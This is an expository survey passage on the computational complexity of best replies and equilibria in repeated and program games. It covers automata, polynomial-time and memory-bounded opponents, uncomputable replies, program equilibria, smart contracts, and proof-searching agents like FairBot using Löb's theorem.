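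SAT illustrates the difficulty. Each clause of a formula with n variables becomes one automaton. The automaton defects for n rounds and treats the replier's moves as values for the variables, with cooperation meaning true and defection meaning false. It then cooperates forever if its clause holds and defects forever if not. About 2n states are enough, because the automaton tracks only the round and whether its clause holds yet. The opponent picks one of these automata uniformly at random.

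All the automata behave alike for the first n rounds, so the replier cannot find out which one it faces until it has made its opening moves. After that, its best move is always to defect, which earns 5 per round if those opening moves satisfy the automaton's clause and 1 if they don't. If they satisfy a fraction s of the clauses, the replier expects an average of 1 + 4s. For a formula with five clauses, the best possible average is therefore 5 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 4.2 if it isn't. Finding the best reply would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

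Ben-Porath also found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of automata the opponent might be using is known in advance, for example because the opponent can only use automata of a certain size. The replier can then track the state each candidate would be in.

Randomness alone does not make the problem hard. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, consider an opponent that randomises in every round, with probabilities that depend only on what both players did in the last k rounds. The replier has seen those rounds too, so it always knows the current probabilities. If the opponent never makes any move with certainty, some best reply uses no randomness and looks back at most k rounds. In one of their examples, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 if only the replier defected,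 0.2 if only the opponent defected, and 0.1 after mutual defection. The best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns the replier an average of 2 per round, while the opponent earns 3.67.

So far the replier could use an automaton of any size. *On players with a bounded number of states* (Papadimitriou, 1992) considers a replier with a limited number of states. *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013) reports that this problem has an efficient solution only if the limit is at least the number of states in the opponent's automaton. The replier can then use a separate state for each of the opponent's states and attach the right move to it. With fewer states, it must sometimes use one state for several of the opponent's, even if these call for different moves, and search for the best compromise. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor,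 Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) summarises the result as showing that a tighter limit on states makes the optimal automaton harder to design.

### Opponents that run in polynomial time

Many simple strategies need more memory than any finite automaton has. One example is to defect exactly when the other player has defected more often than it has cooperated. A program playing this strategy must track the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) therefore allows the opponent to be any program that stays within a limit on time or memory.

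In the version with limited time, the input is a program, a number of rounds and a target payoff. The question is whether any strategy can earn at least the target against that program in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, or whether it always stops. Chen, Tang and Wang get around this by having the program defect if it has not chosen a move within a set polynomial number of steps.

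This question is in NP. The opponent does not randomise, so a reply is a list of moves, and one can check its payoff by playing it against the program. Chen, Tang and Wang show that the question is NP-complete by reducing SAT to it. Their opponent's program contains a formula with n variables. In one version of the construction, the opponent defects for n rounds and reads the replier's moves in those rounds as an assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the opponent cooperates for the remaining m rounds. Otherwise, it keeps defecting.

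In the first n rounds, the replier earns 0 for each cooperation and 1 for each defection. If its assignment satisfies the formula, it can then defect against a cooperating opponent for m rounds and earn another 5m. If not, it earns at most 1 per round, or n + m in total. An opening that satisfies the formula is therefore better than any that does not if 5m > n + m, that is, if m > n/4.

Take again the formula

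(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z),

and let m be 3. As before, two of the eight assignments satisfy it. Making x and z true means cooperating, defecting and cooperating, which earns 1 in the opening and 15 afterwards, for a total of 16. Making only y true earns 2 and then 15, for a total of 17, so this is the best reply. The other six openings lead to totals of between 3 and 6. Constant defection, which would be the best choice in a single round, earns 6.

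With 100 variables and m = 100, a satisfying opening earns at least 500 and any other opening earns at most 200. The opponent only has to check one assignment, but the replier may have to search through $2^{100}$ openings. At a billion openings per second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years. The replier can read the whole formula in the opponent's source code and still not know how to satisfy it.

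Finding a good reply instead of the best one is not much easier. If a satisfying assignment exists, any reply in this example that earns more than 40% of the best possible total must contain one. Adding rounds after the opening lowers this threshold towards 20%.

The difficulty lies in finding the best sequence of moves, since the replier can then store it in a list and play it with almost no computation. A fast method for answering the yes-or-no question would be enough to find the sequence quickly. The replier could use it to find the highest achievable total and then settle the moves one at a time, much as a decision method for SAT can be used to find a satisfying assignment.

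A more powerful opponent can make the best reply harder to compute. Suppose the opponent has an oracle for SAT, a black box that answers any SAT question in one step. Its formula now has two groups of variables. The opponent reads the replier's moves as values for the first group and uses the oracle to check whether the formula then holds for all values of the second. To earn the reward, the replier must find values that pass this check, which is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. More generally, Chen, Tang and Wang prove that if the opponent has an oracle for level i, the best-reply question is complete for level i + 1.

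The replier therefore needs one more level of the hierarchy each time the opponent moves up a level. In a shorter abstract with the same title, Chen and Tang (2015) point out that the hierarchy as a whole is closed under best replies. A replier that can use any level can always find a best reply to an opponent at a given level, but unless the hierarchy collapses, no level is enough to reply to every opponent at that same level.

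### Opponents with limited memory

An opponent with limited memory can still carry out a long computation, one move at a time, if it can reread the whole history of the game and use its own past moves to store intermediate results. Chen, Tang and Wang therefore let the opponent see only the replier's last move and N bits of its own memory, from which it computes its next move and N new bits. Many game-playing programs work similarly, since rereading the entire history before each move would be slow.

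If a circuit does this computation, the opponent is in effect a finite automaton with up to $2^N$ states. Fifty bits of memory allow about $10^{15}$ states. Gilboa's polynomial-time result still applies, but the running time is polynomial in the number of states, which can be exponential in the size of the circuit. The number of rounds may also be exponential in the length of the input, because the input gives that number in ordinary digits.

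Deciding whether a replier can reach a target payoff against such a circuit is PSPACE-complete. The proof of hardness uses a nondeterministic machine, an imaginary computer that can choose between different next steps and accepts its input if some series of choices leads to acceptance. The machine's memory is polynomial in the size of its input, and the opponent stores a full description of the machine's current configuration. In each round until the machine halts, the opponent defects, treats the replier's move as the machine's next choice, and updates the description. The opponent then cooperates for the rest of the game if the machine accepted and defects if it rejected. In a long enough game, the replier can earn a high payoff only if some series of choices makes the machine accept, and deciding whether such a series exists is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

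The problem can be solved using polynomial memory. A procedure that guesses the moves one at a time only has to store the opponent's N bits, the round number and the running total. By a theorem of Walter Savitch, such a procedure can be turned into an ordinary algorithm that also uses polynomial memory, though it may still take exponential time.

Playing the best reply can also take more memory than the opponent has. Chen, Tang and Wang show this for opponents that have no working space beyond their given memory. They define a strategy's size as its memory plus the length of its program. Under a standard conjecture about nondeterministic machines, for every constant T, some opponent of size S in an n-round game has no best reply of this kind with a size below T(S + log n).

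The argument supposes that small best replies always exist. A computer could then try all the small strategies one by one, reusing the same memory, until it found the best reply to an opponent that simulates a nondeterministic machine. The moves of that reply would be the choices that make the machine accept. Deterministic machines could therefore do whatever nondeterministic machines do, using only a constant factor more memory, which contradicts the conjecture.

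### Best replies that no program can compute

If the number of rounds is finite and the opponent's program always stops, a replier with unlimited time can find a best reply by trying every sequence of moves. This search isn't guaranteed to work in an infinitely repeated game. A strategy is computable if a program can work out its next move after any history of the game. Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that some computable strategies for the infinitely repeated game have a best reply but no computable one.

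Knoblauch's result concerns average payoffs. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved a similar result for a large class of games in which later payoffs count for less. They started from the fact that, although every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, finding one may require an algorithm that no automaton can carry out. A general-purpose computer can always carry out that algorithm, but they showed that the problem remains when both players can use any program.

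Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, determined exactly in which two-player games every computable strategy that has a best reply has a computable one, when players are judged by their average payoff. The answer depends on whether the opponent can limit what the replier earns. In rock-paper-scissors the opponent can't, because the replier can run the opponent's program to predict each move and play the move that beats it, which takes hardly more computation than the opponent uses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the replier can earn 5 against cooperation but at most 1 against defection, so the opponent can reward and punish. Dargaj and Simonsen prove that whenever the opponent can do this, it has a computable strategy to which a best reply exists but no best reply is computable. Checking a game for this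 condition takes a single pass through the payoff table.

The opponent sets an endless series of questions and checks the answers later. All possible programs are numbered, and question t is whether program t, given its own number as input, outputs 0 or something else. The replier answers with one of two moves. If program t never stops, either answer will do. The opponent does not have the answers in advance, but it runs each program for longer and longer as the game goes on. If a program stops and its output shows that the replier answered wrongly, the opponent punishes the replier forever.

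No program can answer all these questions correctly. If one could, we could use it to write another program that, on any input t, simulates the game up to question t and checks the replier's answer. The new program outputs a nonzero value if that answer was 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. When it runs on its own number, it stops with the output that the replier's answer ruled out, and the opponent eventually discovers the error. Every question has an acceptable answer, so a best reply exists mathematically, but no computer can play it.

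The loss can be large even if the opponent's program is fast. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, describe a polynomial-time strategy for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator earns 4. Some reply earns an average of 4 against this strategy, but no computable reply gets more than 2.5. The opponent divides the game into phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones put together. It goes through the list of programs and, for each one, repeatedly checks whether the replier's moves in certain earlier rounds match what that program would have played. If they match, the opponent defects for an entire phase. A computable replier will match its own entry again and again. At the end of each punishment phase, it has earned at most 1 per round for half the game and at most 4 per round for the rest, so its average is at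 most 2.5. Fortnow and Whang score a reply by the lowest level to which its average keeps returning, so recovering between punishments does not help.

Some strategies have no best reply, not even an uncomputable one. Dargaj and Simonsen describe a strategy that rewards the replier for waiting. Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, it defects until the replier first defects, in round t, and then defects in one round out of every t + 1 and cooperates in the others. A replier that keeps defecting after round t averages 3 if t is 1, 4.6 if t is 9 and 4.96 if t is 99. Waiting one more round always raises this average, but a replier that waits forever earns nothing.

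### Equilibria between players with limits

If both players have limited computing power and know this about each other, the set of equilibria changes. Chen, Tang and Wang call a pair of strategies an equilibrium for a class, such as polynomial time, if both strategies belong to the class and neither player can gain by switching to another strategy in it. Limiting the players' computing power removes equilibria whose strategies are too complex to play. It can also create new equilibria by removing profitable deviations.

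The proof again uses an opponent that asks questions, but players may now have either a short or a long time limit, and only programs with the long limit can answer the questions in time. The opponent itself can run under the short limit, asking the questions and checking the answers in later rounds. It cooperates until it finds a wrong answer, then defects forever. No player with the short limit can keep answering correctly.

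If the questioner offers a choice in the first round, the other player can take the questions or take an easy option that gives a lower payoff than answering every question correctly. Under the short limit, the easy option is best, and Chen, Tang and Wang show that the details can be arranged so that taking it is an equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium under the long limit, because the other player would gain by answering the questions. The long limit also creates new equilibria, in which one player asks the questions and the other answers them all. Similar results hold for limits on memory, and for the step from polynomial-time programs to programs with no time limit.

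### Two agents that model each other

These results limit what two agents can do if each has the other's program and wants to exploit it. Suppose that agent A can find a best reply to every polynomial-time program. If P differs from NP, then A cannot run in polynomial time. If agent B can also find a best reply to every program in A's class, B needs more power than that class provides, so A is no longer guaranteed to find a best reply to B. For both to have that guarantee, each would need more computational power than the other. The table shows which cases this argument covers.

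| Class of opponents | What it takes to find a best reply to any of them | Is the class itself enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | Polynomial time | No |
| Polynomial-time programs | Solving NP-complete problems | Only if P = NP |
| Polynomial-time programs with an oracle for level i | Solving problems at level i + 1 | Only if the hierarchy collapses |
| Programs with polynomial memory | Polynomial memory | Yes |
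| All programs, in an infinitely repeated game | More than any program can do | No |

Polynomial memory is the exception. Chen, Tang and Wang prove that, for a finite number of rounds, a replier with polynomial memory can find a best reply to any opponent with polynomial memory. Such agents can take exponential time, so the class includes programs that would be far too slow in practice. The replier may also need a larger polynomial memory bound than its opponent.

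Two agents with similar computing power can sometimes play best replies to each other. The hardness results concern a replier that must handle every program in a class, but in an equilibrium each player only needs a best reply to the strategy the other one actually uses. In the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with average payoffs, tit for tat is a best reply to itself, as Burkov and Chaib-draa note. It has two states, and checking the three cycles in the table above is enough to confirm that no strategy earns more than 3 against it. Grim trigger, another two-state automaton, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever, is also a best reply to itself.

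A player may even have good reason to choose a program that is easy to answer. A player that wants a high payoff would not normally choose the program in the SAT construction, because that program earns little whether or not the replier solves its puzzle. If the replier solves it, the program cooperates for m rounds while the replier defects, so the program earns nothing in those rounds. If the replier fails, both players do best to defect, and the program earns 1 per round. By contrast, two players that both use tit for tat earn 3 per round each.

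This objection does not apply to every hard opponent. Dargaj and Simonsen also construct Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game in which one player's strategy is computable but has no computable best reply. The questions come only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, which are too rare to affect the average payoff, so the questioner loses nothing by asking them. In the other rounds, both players follow an ordinary equilibrium. But the other player's strategy in such an equilibrium must answer every question correctly, which no program can do.

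## Strategies that depend on each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the others before choosing a move. An opponent can therefore react to the replier's program itself, even in a single round, whereas in the repeated games above it could react only to the replier's past moves. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game.

### Cooperating with copies

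*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies a very short program for the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other player's program has the same text and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Defecting is still the better reply to any fixed move, but here a player who switches programs also changes the other program's move.

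The program only has to compare two texts, which takes time proportional to their length, and doesn't have to predict anything. It needs its own text for the comparison, which it can receive as an input. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, points out that it could instead reproduce its own text, as some short programs do. Oesterheld traces the idea of cooperating with copies to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

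Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria. Their payoffs are exactly those that the players can reach with some combination of mixed strategies and that give each player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold it with their choice of mixed strategies when it replies as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 1. To sustain the agreed payoffs, the players use a program that contains each player's agreed strategy and, for each player, a punishment that holds it to its threat point. If all the texts match, each program plays its own part of the agreement. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player. The punishment comes in the same round as the deviation, unlike in similar theorems for repeated games, where it comes in later rounds.

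The theorem also allows unequal agreements. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates with probability one half, the first earns 1.5 on average and the second earns 4. Both amounts are above 1, so some program sustains this outcome. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against one that always defects. The players therefore have to agree on one of many equilibria before they write their programs, and then write exactly the same text.

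The programs must also be able to detect changes in each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers programs that receive only partial information about each other. It proves that if each player can always switch to any other move without altering what its opponent observes, the pure program equilibria lead only to the outcomes of the original game's pure Nash equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs has the same weakness if the program can recognize the tests and behave differently in the real game.

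### Comparing behaviour

Comparing program texts takes little computation, but it treats programs that do the same thing as different if their texts differ. Howard noted that a few extra spaces are enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an agent written in C++ and another written in Python that defect against each other. Oesterheld calls the equilibrium brittle for this reason. The program defects even against other programs designed to cooperate in the same situation.

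A natural fix is to cooperate if the other program behaves the same way, whatever its text. But no algorithm can check this for every program. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a check for any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The difficulty remains even if every submitted program is certain to stop. For any program P, one can write a player Q that runs P for one step per character of its opponent's text, then defects if P has stopped and cooperates otherwise. Q always reaches a decision. If P never stops, Q behaves like a program that always cooperates. If P stops after a million steps, Q defects against every opponent whose text has at least a million characters. An algorithm that could tell whether Q behaves like a program that always cooperates would therefore decide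 whether P ever stops, which no algorithm can do for every P.

In a single encounter, a program only needs to predict what its opponent will do against it. It could do this by searching for a proof of the opponent's action or by running the opponent's code. Tennenholtz prevented programs from simulating each other forever by using a programming language without loops, in which every program stops.

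*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) allows arbitrary programs but reduces a player's payoff the longer its program runs. If the program takes t steps, the payoff is multiplied by $δ^t$, where δ is slightly below 1, and a player whose program never stops earns nothing. Fortnow suggests a δ of about $1 - 10^{-12}$, at which a trillion steps would reduce a player's payoff by about 63%. In equilibrium, the programs compare texts as before and finish quickly. If the texts do not match, a program runs the opposing program to find its move, then plays the move that most reduces the opponent's payoff.

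This is a harsher punishment than Tennenholtz's. In matching pennies with a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, a deviator in Tennenholtz's model can flip a coin and earn one half on average. Fortnow's programs cannot randomise, although players may choose among programs at random. The punisher can therefore work out the deviator's move and hold the deviator's payoff to 0. If the penalty for computation is small enough, an agreement under which one player wins about 90% of the time can be an equilibrium.

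The players can also coordinate their moves without a mediator. Each puts a random string into its program, and the programs combine the two strings to select a pair of moves. The result is random as long as at least one string is, so neither player can bias it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they could use this to choose at random which player defects while the other cooperates, for an average of almost 2.5 each.

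Discounting also rules out some equilibria. Fortnow considers chess with payoffs of 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. If perfect play requires searching the whole game tree, a player would get a lower discounted payoff from searching than from resigning at once.

### Decision trees with conditions

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, look for a middle way between comparing texts and comparing arbitrary programs. They restrict strategies to a simple form that lets a player set conditions on what the others do. A strategy is a tree that branches in two at every round. One branch carries a condition and leads to one move, and the other is the "else" case and leads to the alternative move. The conditions can use "and", "or" and "not" to combine statements about any player's past, present or future moves, including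 those of the player using the strategy.

An encounter is a group of players with one such tree each. An outcome picks one path through each tree. Van der Hoek and colleagues accept an outcome as reasonable if every condition on its paths is true. They called such outcomes stable in an earlier version of the paper and coherent in the journal version. Payoffs play no part in the definition, so an outcome can be stable even if the players chose their conditions unwisely.

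In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player only has to specify when it cooperates. The number of stable outcomes can be anything from none to all four:

| Player 1 cooperates if | Player 2 cooperates if | Stable outcomes (player 1's move first) |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 defects | None |
| Player 2 cooperates | Any case | Both cooperate |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate; both defect |
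| Both cooperate | At least one cooperates | Both cooperate; defect and cooperate; both defect |
| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | All four |

The third row has two players with the strategy "I cooperate if you do". This strategy is consistent with both players cooperating, which makes both conditions true, and with both defecting, which makes both conditions false. If only one cooperated, it would violate its strategy, because its condition would be false. So neither player can end up cooperating with a defector, however the players word their conditions. But the strategies don't determine which of the two stable outcomes will occur, whereas two copies of Tennenholtz's program always cooperate.

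In the first row, player 1 copies player 2 and player 2 does the opposite of player 1, so any pair of moves violates one player's strategy. In the last row, each player's condition refers only to its own move. Cooperating makes the condition true and defecting makes it false, so either move is consistent with the player's strategy.

The condition "if I cooperate, you do too" removes the bad outcome of the third row. When both players defect, the condition is true because its first half is false, so both should have cooperated. Only mutual cooperation is therefore stable. (Van der Hoek and colleagues also list mutual defection as stable here, but their definition excludes it.) However, the new condition leaves no stable outcome against a player that always defects, because it is false if its owner cooperates and true if its owner defects.

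### When there is exactly one stable outcome

When strategies depend on each other in a circle, there can be more than one stable outcome. Van der Hoek and colleagues draw a graph with a point for every player in every round, and an arrow wherever one decision depends on another. If the graph has no cycles, there is exactly one stable outcome. To find it, one settles the decisions that depend on nothing, then those that depend only on decisions already settled, and so on. Strategies that refer only to the past, such as tit for tat and grim trigger, never create cycles. A condition about the future can create one. For example, if each of two players defects whenever the other defects in any round, past or future, then cooperating throughout and defecting throughout are both stable.

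The same structure occurs in Boolean networks, which biologists use to model how genes switch each other on and off. Each component of a network is on or off, and a rule computes its next state from the current states. A fixed point is a combination of states that the rules leave unchanged. If "on" stands for cooperation, a one-round encounter is a Boolean network whose fixed points are the stable outcomes. *Robert's theorem*, which *Period Piece* (2026) presents as the seminal result on these networks, likewise guarantees a unique fixed point if the dependencies have no cycles.

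Results about cycles in these networks explain the first and third rows of the table. Bridoux, Durbec and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity of fixed point counting problems in Boolean Networks*, call a cycle negative if it contains an odd number of dependencies in which one component pushes another the opposite way, and positive if the number is even. When every component depends on every other, directly or through intermediaries, the network has at least two fixed points, or stable outcomes, if all its cycles are positive, and none if all are negative. Two copycats form a positive cycle, while a copycat and a contrarian form a negative one. Two contrarians also form a positive cycle, and exactly one of them cooperates in each of their two stable outcomes. Most large groups have cycles of both kinds, and then the signs alone do not determine how many stable outcomes exist.

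### From a formula to an encounter

Checking whether a given outcome is stable takes polynomial time, because it only requires evaluating the conditions along the chosen paths. Deciding whether a stable outcome exists is therefore in NP, with the outcome as the certificate. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete by translating each SAT instance into an encounter.

Each variable becomes a player that cooperates if it cooperates. As in the last row of the table, such a player can make either move, so it can represent true by cooperating and false by defecting. One more player checks the formula. This checker defects if the formula is false and the checker itself cooperates. Otherwise, it cooperates.

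The checker cannot defect in a stable outcome, because its condition for defecting requires it to cooperate. It must therefore cooperate, so that condition must be false. When the checker cooperates, the condition is false only if the formula is true.

Take once more the formula

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

The encounter has four players and sixteen outcomes. If x and z cooperate and y defects, the formula is true, the checker cooperates, and the outcome is stable. If x, y and z all cooperate, the last clause is false. Whichever move the checker made, it should then have made the other, so neither outcome is stable. In the only other stable outcome, y and the checker cooperate while x and z defect. These two stable outcomes match the formula's two satisfying assignments.

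The problem is just as hard when players cannot set conditions on their own moves. Two players who copy each other have two stable outcomes, so the pair can represent a variable. Two more players can replace the checker. The first cooperates if the formula is true or the second defects, and the second copies the first. If the formula is true, both cooperate, but if it is false, the first does the opposite of the second, as in the top row of the table, and no outcome is stable. A formula with n variables becomes an encounter of 2n + 2 players, each with conditions only on other players' moves.

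Deciding whether an encounter has no stable outcome is co-NP-complete. A single stable outcome is a short certificate that the answer is "no", and the translation turns every unsatisfiable formula into an encounter without stable outcomes. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that counting the stable outcomes is #P-complete, because the outcomes correspond one to one to the formula's satisfying assignments.

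### The number of mutually dependent players

The construction needs more players as the formula grows. If the number of players is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by checking every combination of paths, since k players with at most s paths in each tree have at most $s^k$ combinations. Two players with ten-round strategies have 1,024 paths each, which gives about a million combinations. Twenty players with one-round strategies also have about a million, although their strategies can be written in only twenty lines, and a hundred such players have about $10^{30}$.

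The difficulty depends on how many players are tied together in cycles, not on the total number of players. Suppose that a thousand players each make one of two moves, and that all circular dependence runs through three of them. We can try each of the eight combinations of moves for those three, work out the other 997 moves in order, and then check whether the three players' conditions hold. In general, if fixing the moves of k players removes the circular dependence, $2^k$ such attempts are enough.

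Having few players makes the problem easier only if their trees are written out in full. A tree for n rounds has $2^n$ paths, but a short rule may describe it. One player could follow the rule "cooperate if I cooperate" for n rounds, and in round n + 1 apply the checker's condition to its own earlier moves. Deciding whether this strategy has a stable outcome is again as hard as SAT, even though the player depends only on itself.

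### Commitments made in order

Players can avoid circularity by committing one after another. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies this for smart contracts, which are programs on a shared public ledger that can act for their owners. In the paper's model, a contract permanently rules out some of its owner's later moves. The first contract's restrictions can also depend on which contracts the other players choose afterwards.

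In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first player could deploy a contract that cooperates if the second player's contract rules out defection, and defects otherwise. The second player then earns 3 if its contract rules out defection and at most 1 if it doesn't, so both cooperate. Tennenholtz's program achieves the same result, but here the two players do not need identical programs.

Because the players commit in order and no player is ever indifferent between two results, the game has a single predicted outcome. Finding it can still be hard, since the first player must choose a contract that works well for every contract the second might choose, and so on for later players. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that in games with k contracts where players may not see all earlier moves, the problem is at least as hard as any at level k of the polynomial hierarchy. For a single contract, they build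 a game in which the contract sets the variables of a circuit and the other players' best replies compute the circuit's output.

For games in which players see all earlier moves, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an algorithm that handles two contracts in time proportional to the size of the game tree multiplied by the number of its endpoints. With three contracts the problem is in NP, and they conjecture that it is NP-complete. With no limit on the number of contracts, it is PSPACE-hard.

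## Agents that search for proofs about each other

Two players who both use the strategy "I cooperate if you do" may end up either cooperating or defecting. A program that looks for a proof of the other player's cooperation removes this ambiguity. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. An earlier name for such a program is FairBot.

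CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise.

The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms and rules for reasoning about whole numbers. Because programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, the system can express statements about what a program does, whatever language it is written in. The limit k on proof length matters even for simple facts. CupodBot(10) cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects fits in ten symbols. With a limit of a billion symbols, it finds a proof and defects.

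If the system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, since it cooperates only after proving that its opponent does too. CupodBot never defects against a cooperator, but it can cooperate with a defector.

### Why two copies of DupocBot cooperate

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Such a proof seems to require a proof about the other copy's proof, and so on without end, which would make both searches fail and both copies defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the copies would do, and around 95% expected them to defect.

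A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 explains this. It states that if a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Suppose for now that proofs may have any length, and let p be the statement that both copies cooperate. A proof of p would make both copies cooperate, and the system can prove this from their code. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove p, so the copies find the proof and cooperate.

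Applied to this case, the proof of Löb's theorem has five steps:

1. A standard technique for self-reference produces a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then both copies cooperate".
2. Suppose that L is provable. The system can then check that proof, and so can also prove "L is provable". Together with L, this gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
3. Both copies find that proof and cooperate. So if L is provable, both copies cooperate.
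4. The conclusion of step 3 is L itself. The system can carry out all this reasoning, so L is provable.
5. By step 3, both copies cooperate.

No proof has to contain an endless chain of other proofs, because the sentence L refers to itself.

If the programs act on a statement when they find a proof of it, the argument shows that the statement is true, whether it is about cooperation or defection. CupodBot looks for a proof of defection, and Critch and colleagues prove that two copies of it defect against each other when k is large.

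Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study FairBots with no limit on proof length. They credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. One can prove from the FairBots' code that A is true if B is provable, and that B is true if A is provable. A proof of "A and B" would yield proofs of both, so "A and B" is true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem applies again. The programs can therefore be in different languages, and can even use different proof systems if these have enough in common. This avoids the brittleness of programs that cooperate only with exact copies. However, these agents cannot run on a real computer, since a search without a limit never ends if no proof exists.

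### Proofs of limited length

Critch (2019) proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Let p(k) be a statement that depends on a number k. Suppose the system can prove, for all k at once, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true". Then, if f(k) grows fast enough, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two copies of DupocBot(k), f(k) is k.

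*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a preprint of that paper, gives the conditions on proof length. The system must be able to write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, the system must be able to prove in at most E(n) symbols that such a proof exists, for some computable function E. The function f(k) must also grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. According to the preprint, E(n) is likely to be proportional to n for practical proof systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k.

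The logarithm appears because one general proof covers all large values of k. The sentence L becomes a family of sentences L(k), each about proofs of at most g(k) symbols, where g(k) is more than log k but much less than k. Steps 1 to 3 give a single proof of fixed length for the whole family. Applying it to a particular k mostly requires writing out k, which takes about log k binary digits, or 40 for a trillion. So for large k, the proof of L(k) fits within g(k) symbols, and the proof that both copies cooperate fits within k.

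Duclaux and colleagues proved the condition on verification for a specific proof system, taking E to be a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because every power of log k is eventually smaller than k. But $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ falls below k only when k passes about $3 \times 10^{32}$. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists, but it doesn't show that any practical k lies above it.

The preprint also proves that two different fair agents with different limits cooperate if both limits are large enough. An agent is fair if it cooperates whenever a short enough proof exists that its opponent cooperates with it, where the allowed length increases with the length of the opponent's code. Critch and colleagues extend the argument to programs that randomise. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q once it has proved that the other cooperates with probability at least q. If q is at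 least one half and k is large, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

### The cost of the search

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* notes that this problem is NP-complete. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves that it is NP-complete even for propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no statements about all numbers.

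The certificate for a "yes" answer is the proof, which one can check in polynomial time. This requires the input to give the limit on proof length, k, in unary, as k marks. In ordinary digits, k takes only about log k symbols, so a proof of k symbols could be exponentially longer than the input.

SAT reduces to this problem. The reduction maps a formula to the statement "some assignment makes this formula true" and a number k that is polynomial in the formula's length. If the formula is satisfiable, a proof of the statement can name a satisfying assignment and check each clause within k symbols. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the statement is false and has no proof of any length.

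An opponent can present DupocBot with the same problem. Suppose the opponent's code contains a formula, and it tries every assignment and cooperates if one satisfies the formula. It may take exponential time to run, but if the formula is satisfiable, there is a short proof that it cooperates. The proof shows that the program tries every assignment and then gives one that works. If k is large enough for this proof, DupocBot has to solve SAT to decide what to do.

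If the formula is unsatisfiable, this opponent defects, and CupodBot defects only if it finds a proof of that within k symbols. No known form of certificate for unsatisfiability is always short, so the shortest proof may be longer than k symbols, in which case CupodBot cooperates while its opponent defects.

When k is written in unary, deciding whether DupocBot(k) cooperates with a given opponent is therefore in NP, and deciding whether CupodBot(k) does is in co-NP. A single proof is enough to show that DupocBot will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates only if no text of up to k symbols proves that its opponent defects, and there is no known short way to show this in general.

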